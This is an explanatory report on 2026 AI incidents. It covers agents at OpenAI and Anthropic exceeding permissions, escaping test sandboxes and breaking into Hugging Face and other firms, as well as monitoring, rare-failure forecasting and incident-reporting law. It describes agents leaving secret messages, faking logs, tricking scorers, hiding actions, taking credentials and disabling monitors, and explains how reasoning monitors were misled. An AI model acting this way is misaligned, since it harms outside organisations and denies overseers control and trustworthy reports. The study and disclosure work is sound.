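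By the time the system card appeared on 7 April, Anthropic had observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes. It sometimes obtained passwords or other credentials it was not supposed to have, and in rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic believes the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks and had no separate hidden aim.

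The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning of these behaviours. Anthropic says this was because its automated tester had trouble simulating the very long working sessions in which they occurred, and because a small group could not reproduce the variety of tasks that staff later gave the model. It also says the short deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures.

The behaviours were also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs during internal use. Its standard automated audit consists of 2,300 test sessions. A behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions has only about a 21% chance of appearing in 2,300 of them. Testers can improve those odds by choosing scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, but only if they have some idea of what provokes it.

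Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) relies heavily on evidence from internal use. One advantage is that real work contains no test for the model to recognise. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview was considering whether it was being tested.

Anthropic also used the incidents to change the model's training, adding exercises that penalised it for exceeding its permissions, taking destructive shortcuts or doing more than the user had asked. The exercises didn't copy the situations in which the incidents had happened, so any improvement in similar situations would suggest the model had learned something more general. Severe incidents became much rarer in later versions, although Anthropic says the tendency has not completely disappeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a later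 model, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions on the internet during a British government test.

Internal use can also miss faults, because staff give a model less varied and less hostile tasks than the public would. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's audit missed the fault, though audits had caught the planted faults in earlier exercises. Its monitoring system could recognise the bad behaviour, but the way staff then used models would never have triggered that behaviour, though a new tool or way of working could have.

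Outside partners reported no serious incidents of this kind during their own pilot. That is mildly reassuring, but the pilot was small and its results depended on what the partners noticed and chose to report.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar experience with a model it built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described failures during limited internal use that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

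Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one task, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model got around a restriction on outside access and also posted them to a public software site. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited it. The disclosure did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't reverse it, even though very few people had access to the model.

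In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could approve each step without detecting what the steps would do together.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It found that the model became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has checked it. It then restored limited access.

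OpenAI first tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI gives no numbers, and even a perfect score on a small set would leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, if the safeguards had caught all of 20 unwanted actions, they could still miss up to about 14% of such actions at the 95% confidence level. The replays did not match the original runs exactly, because the model's behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not fully reconstruct the original conditions. The replayed situations came from the same kind of internal use that had prompted the new safeguards, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of failure.

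OpenAI also graded its own results. One command it classed as low severity would have tried to shut down every process the model could reach on a machine, but it timed out before it ran. Another developer might reasonably have treated this as a serious near miss.

OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't say how much people used the model in that time or how long it took to notice the original failures. It did find those failures while access was limited to staff, whereas it recognised the problem with GPT-4o only after the update had reached everyone.

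### Forecasting rare behaviours

Developers can sometimes estimate how a known kind of failure will grow as a model is used more. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gets more information from each test than whether the model passed or failed.

A model's answers vary, so the same query might produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure it by repeating the query many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular answer. Most queries have a tiny elicitation probability, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest. As a release grows, users are likely to send queries with a higher elicitation probability than any in the test.

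To predict how bad the worst query will be, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and fit a curve to them. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests the shape of the curve. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query among n, then:

−log p ≈ C / nᵏ

The test results determine C and k. Suppose the worst query among 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst among 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −log p (in base 10) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that each further tenfold increase in queries will reduce it by a third of its current value.

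| Number of queries | −log p | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly see no failure. But according to the forecast, a release with a million queries would probably include a query that produces the behaviour about once in 15 attempts.

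Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

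They also forecast how often a model would choose answers that sought power or avoided shutdown under different standing instructions. The average error was only about five percentage points, but the test used artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

The longest forecasts in the study covered releases about a thousand times larger than the test. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, at least a million times as many as a thousand-query test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but nobody has checked. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, although attackers adapt and users find new tasks. Developers could partly address this by repeating the forecast with queries from actual use. They could then see the elicitation probability rise before the behaviour occurred.

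The method still requires someone to decide which behaviour to measure. It would not have helped with GPT-4o, whose flattery was common enough that a simple test would have found it, but OpenAI did not include one. The method would also be expensive for an agent that works for days, because a developer would have to repeat very long tasks many times.

### Which failures become public

Nearly all the evidence about these cases comes from the companies that built the models. OpenAI could hardly avoid explaining GPT-4o's flattery, because everyone who used ChatGPT could see it. Outsiders would probably never have learned about most of the internal incidents if OpenAI and Anthropic had not published them. Companies have less reason to publicise a limited release that missed a serious failure, or a warning that managers ignored. OpenAI already had a policy of iterative deployment when it concluded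 from its long-running model that the approach works.

However, the reports do include some unflattering details. OpenAI admitted that it had released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy an outside tester had found. It redacted parts of its risk report but planned to show those parts to some external reviewers.

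A few well-documented cases are enough to show that real use can reveal failures that tests miss, so selective publication does little to weaken that conclusion. But selective publication makes it impossible to estimate how often limited release catches serious failures. Companies would have to report every limited release, including those that found nothing, along with the serious failures that appeared later. Microsoft published something close to this for Gandalf, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has provided a comparable count.

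*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. Such a board could bring in a wider range of users, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. But the board would also need to see records of internal use, because the most serious failures of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model appeared there.

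## How quickly have AI developers noticed incidents and learned from them?

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened before any release, even a limited one. While OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack, the models broke into real organisations' computers. OpenAI took nine days to trace the largest breach to its own test, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its breaches.

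Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI agent under test can harm strangers if it reaches the internet. Companies therefore run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off. They also switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure everything the agent can do. Safety then depends on the sandbox containing the agent, and on someone noticing quickly if it gets out.

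### The Hugging Face breach

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately on hacking exercises, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another.

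OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August 2026, trace the problem back to May.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training began leaving messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
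| 4–7 July | Agents overloaded a shared software service, which failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, fixed the flaws they knew of, and let tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
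| 19–20 July | A security tool raised another alert | Staff stopped the test, found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and contacted the company |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

On 20 July, the day it made the connection, OpenAI published its account of how limited internal use had exposed the failures of its long-running model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* identifies the May sighting and the June alert as missed chances. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a security fault in one service. Rebuilding that service happened to erase the messages, but the agents started a new board within days.

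The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so an alert about probing is weak evidence that anything is wrong. But the responders had also worked out that the agents were exchanging messages and using a shared service to reach further into the network, which was not part of the exercise.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and staff had let the test continue after an alert on 27 June.

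A new rule deals with this problem more directly by requiring responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff no longer have to prove that a test is dangerous before stopping it, as the Challenger engineers had to do with the launch. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve its restart.

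OpenAI stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It also paused some training of models meant for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

### The outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

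The investigators also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce answers without solving their exercises properly, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting them. Many reports had wrongly said that the agents attacked to steal the answers. A company that believed those reports might respond by hiding the answers better, which would leave the actual motive in place.

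OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so their report can't explain why the warnings in May and June had no effect. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's own report includes none of its employees' reasoning either. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat of 27 June would want to know how the on-call staff interpreted what they saw.

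### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

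All three incidents occurred in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and accessed several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

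The fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The AI agent used to find relevant transcripts in the July search had missed a whole set of them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

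This is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a search that finds four out of four could still miss about half of all such incidents. Anthropic also designed the search after studying those cases, so the search may do less well on other kinds of incidents.

### The revised explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as mainly an operational failure. It argued that the models had been wrong about where they were because their instructions were wrong. It also found it somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

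Further experiments weakened both points. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from moments in the original transcript and changed the evidence it was shown. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same computer output without the earlier history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

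Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which the company calls biased reasoning. It also found the models reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The company now says that in July it relied too heavily on what the models said about their beliefs.

The research model's good behaviour was partly luck. When researchers restarted it from the point where it had backed away, it backed away again only about 5.5% of the time.

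As in the Lion Air crash, a real fault outside the product made it easier to overlook the fault inside. In Anthropic's defence, it published its first account a week after starting the search, said the account might change, and corrected it within six weeks. If it had waited for a full explanation, other companies would have had less reason to check their own tests in July.

### Causes and replication

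Anthropic's audits before release had not found behaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no permitted solution. However, Anthropic had seen milder biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models and described them publicly. These look like precursors, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff had grown used to them, as NASA did with damaged O-rings, or had reasonably judged them minor.

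Anthropic found no single root cause, but it regrets its choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks deliberately made impossible, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. Staff found the version without this training much more usable. It did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose the more usable version, much as OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update because users liked it.

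To compare models, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that no model could solve within the rules. It also tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox during other kinds of computing work. The table lists some of the models from oldest to newest.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
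| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The fall from about 80% to about 30% in the hacking exercise is weak evidence of rapid learning, because Mythos 5 was an outlier. The two newest models did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, versions of which had been involved in real incidents. The sandbox escape results show a clearer improvement.

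Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact percentages, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

The hacking exercise also helps to explain why ordinary testing missed the problem. In the July search, six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Even if an audit of 2,300 sessions had resembled those tests, it would have had only about a 9% chance of including such a run. But when researchers recreated the conditions, Mythos 5 misbehaved in most runs. The behaviour was rare mainly because the conditions were rare, so testers would have gained more from varying the conditions than from adding runs.

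### Testing the monitors on past incidents

Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on its released models would have blocked all of them, but these filters block hacking in general, so nobody could run a hacking test with them on.

Since July, Anthropic has built live monitors that look for attempts to leave the sandbox. If a monitor detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the old transcripts. This was a favourable test because the designers already knew what had gone wrong.

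An offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, did much worse on the most serious case, flagging only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The transcripts repeatedly described the model's surroundings as simulated, which led the monitor, also an AI model, to classify the actions as permitted. When researchers removed Mythos 5's stated reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

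The same monitor would have caught the research model's break-in, but probably only because that model identified the harm in its reasoning. Monitors that read a model's reasoning seem to work best when that reasoning is candid. OpenAI's new precautions rely heavily on such monitors. Its agents' reasoning had been very open about their attempts to deceive the scorer, but a future model's reasoning might be less open, or the model might reach a convenient wrong conclusion without intending to deceive.

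Agents can also threaten the monitoring itself. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

### False tips and visa forms

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and worked around limits on its access to data and web pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

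The best documented case happened on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

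The visa form incident is less well documented. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after practice versions of the task had failed to load.

In response, Anthropic has restricted some types of internet access while it tests its models and is changing its training, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The company says most of these cases were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The break-ins involved a more dangerous form of the same tendency.

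### How long each step took

| Incident | Event | Developer recognised it | Public disclosure | Event to recognition | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents' messages and internet access | 12–26 May | Late May, by one team | 5 August | Two weeks at most | 10–12 weeks |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days | 10 days |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September | About 7 months | 7–8 months |
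| Anthropic: three other break-ins | April or later | 24 July | 30 July | Up to 4 months | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October | Up to 81 days | 83 days |
| Anthropic: visa forms | May and August | By 9 October | 9 October | Up to 5 months | Up to 5 months |

*Delays run from the start of each event. OpenAI described the May activity at a security conference on 5 August, but revealed only on 26 August that a team had noticed it at the time.*

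Once the companies understood that their models had broken into other organisations, they usually said so within days or a few weeks. Most of the delay came before they understood this, whereas with withdrawn drugs much of it often came after the first report of harm.

These delays are short compared with those in medicine, but an agent can do a lot in nine days. Each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a check the next morning might have been too late to prevent harm.

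Automatic defences run by others sometimes reacted faster than the developers did. The public software library where Mythos 5 had published its package removed it in less than an hour, and the police website filtered out the false tip. But neither response led anyone to the source. Break-ins are common, so victims have little reason to suspect an AI company's test, and developers can't count on hearing about this kind of failure from them.

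### Single fixes and wider lessons

OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July are the clearest example of fixing one fault without learning the wider lesson. Responders closed the route that agents had used to take control of the shared service. Tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet by another route. The repairs had not made the agents any less likely to look for one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone will not be enough as agents become more capable.

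Both companies' responses address the risk of giving agents tasks they cannot complete. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises in its test, and that those 198 made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Agents that could not complete a task kept looking for other ways to succeed. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution, to state what the model may and may not touch, and to check the sandbox before every test.

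It is too early to say how well the new training works. Anthropic's newer models showed less biased reasoning than Mythos 5, but the company did not track this behaviour closely until it investigated the incidents. It attributes the improvement to other changes in training, so the improvement is poor evidence that Anthropic had learned from these failures.

The best evidence of learning is how quickly the warning passed between companies. Anthropic started its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents a day later. In 1974, by contrast, United Airlines' warning about the approach to Washington never reached TWA. Anthropic also used details that OpenAI shared about its incident to build a simplified simulation of the attack. None of Anthropic's ordinary models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did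 in 38% of runs.

In the weeks after the breach, Meta said that one of its models had also hacked a real system during testing. In September, the Indian Express reported on a similar case that Google had confirmed, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. By autumn, four large developers had acknowledged similar failures.

The lesson spread less well to other kinds of work. Anthropic's July search covered hacking tests in which Claude should have had no internet access. If Cross's dates are right, agents were still submitting visa forms in August. Anthropic had spent much of the spring strengthening its own security, but it admits it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

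### What companies' own reports leave out

The number of incidents disclosed can't show which of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta has the safest tests. A company that discloses more incidents may have more dangerous models, or it may have searched harder. Anthropic's total, for example, rose from three to four because it searched again.

The cases also provide little evidence about ordinary use, because the most serious ones happened with safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer systems more than a hundredfold. That estimate comes from preliminary experiments on the same set of hacking exercises, whereas customers give agents a much wider range of work.

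Companies also choose which incidents count as serious. Anthropic reported in September that the search of 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins, and a month later it disclosed the false tip and the visa forms. The disclosure didn't contradict the September report, but a reader in September could easily have concluded that there was nothing more to report.

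METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has given METR a broader assignment than OpenAI did. Anthropic's runs for at least eight weeks, includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

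## Would the rules on AI incident reporting capture the failures that have occurred?

In 2026 AI companies mostly decided for themselves which incidents to disclose. Reporting laws are meant to limit that choice. By November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had such laws for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). New York and Illinois have since adopted their own. Whether each law would cover a case like the Hugging Face breach, in which agents in an OpenAI test hacked the company, depends on a few words in its definition of a reportable incident.

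### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

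- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company could therefore argue that a disaster nobody could have foreseen did not come from a catastrophic risk. If anyone had been hurt, though, the company might still have to report a loss of control.

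OpenAI lost control of its agents at Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt and no one has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion, so deception is the remaining ground for reporting the incident. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. They were in a hacking test, which is not obviously a test "designed to elicit" deception of OpenAI. If it wasn't, the answer depends on whether their behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define how large an increase is material.

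California officials decided that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August. OpenAI and outside investigators published their detailed findings sixteen days later. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

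SB 53's incident rules could apply even though OpenAI was only testing the models. The law requires a separate safety report when a developer releases a model to others, but its incident rules also cover models that never leave the company, and the reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. The main obstacle to reporting was the requirement of actual harm, which legislators added late. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, amendments made to satisfy opponents limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits.

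A later disclosure may fit the deception rule better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one.

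### New York, Illinois and the problem of deadlines

New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both give developers 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days, but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. It concludes that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition. An earlier version of the New York bill would have required developers to report incidents that had only the potential for serious harm (San Francisco Public Press, 2025). That wording would have been much more likely to cover the Hugging Face incident.

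Shorter deadlines would have made little difference to most of the incidents of 2026, because the delay usually came before the company knew what had happened. Anthropic's search in July missed a break-in from January. The company discovered it in August, and a 72-hour deadline would have started only then.

A reporting deadline could have shortened two delays, but only if the rules' definition of an incident had covered them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, then waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and only did so when a newspaper asked.

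### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of those models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its model to the incident at Hugging Face on 20 July, so under the five-day deadline it would have had until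 25 July to report it.

The Act doesn't list hacking as a serious incident. Its definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, criticises the definition as vague. A lawyer could argue either way about whether running programs on Hugging Face's servers and copying its private code was "serious harm to property". The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that its guidance isn't binding, and they think it is unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future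 ones may not be.

Internal use is a bigger problem under the Act than in California, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. If no other model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply.

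OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Even a report like this one, which the company may not have been required to make, is useful because officials can ask about what it leaves out.

### The federal steps of October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report these breakouts. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted visa applications on a government website, a new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A day later, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency, or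 NSA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents (Hoefer, 2026).

The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition includes events that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

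By this definition, the actions of OpenAI's agents in May and early July, before the breach, were probably control incidents too. Under the practices, companies should preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen controls before resuming, but OpenAI resumed its tests after fixing only the flaws it knew about. The practices might have prevented that, but they did not yet exist, and they are voluntary.

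| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Words that matter most | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | "death or bodily injury"; "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Not reportable, according to the state |
| New York and Illinois | Take effect in 2027 | Essentially the same as California's | Probably not reportable |
| EU AI Act | In force | "serious harm to property"; exclusion of research models | Reported, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to be |
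| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary | "significant uninstructed actions" | Almost certainly covered, probably along with earlier events |

### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. That would remove the requirement of actual harm and the exclusion of research models.

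The brief also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach under terms set by OpenAI, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why staff let the test continue after the 27 June alert.

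Two other proposals concern evidence. One would require developers to preserve specified data, including records such as the agents' messages that OpenAI's July repairs erased. The other would create more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever was running it, which would help victims of a break-in find out who was responsible.

Kara also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

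These changes would have extended the law to the early warnings at OpenAI, but the reports might have come too late to stop the attack. If the company had treated the alert of 27 June as a near miss, its report would have been due by 30 June under New York's 72-hour limit, but not until 12 July, in the middle of the attack, under California's 15-day limit. Even with the earlier report, an official would have had to see the alert's importance more clearly than OpenAI's own staff, who had better information. Near-miss reports are more likely to help by revealing a pattern across several companies than by stopping a particular attack.

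### Too many reports

A law that covered every near miss could produce more reports than anyone could read, a problem the reporting system for English hospitals already has. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in under 0.01% of Mythos Preview's outputs. Even at that rate, a company whose agents produced 100 million outputs a month could have up to 10,000 attempts to report each month.

The rules could require individual reports of serious events and only monthly counts of minor ones. The amount of use would need to be reported with the counts, so that officials could tell a rising failure rate from a growing number of agents. Someone would still have to decide which events were serious. The federal practices rely on the word "significant", which a developer will usually be the first to interpret.

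### Legal exposure

Hoefer points out that engineers can learn from a candid report what failed, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also learn from it what the company knew and when. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If that is correct, the failure could have been foreseen, although it was not. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

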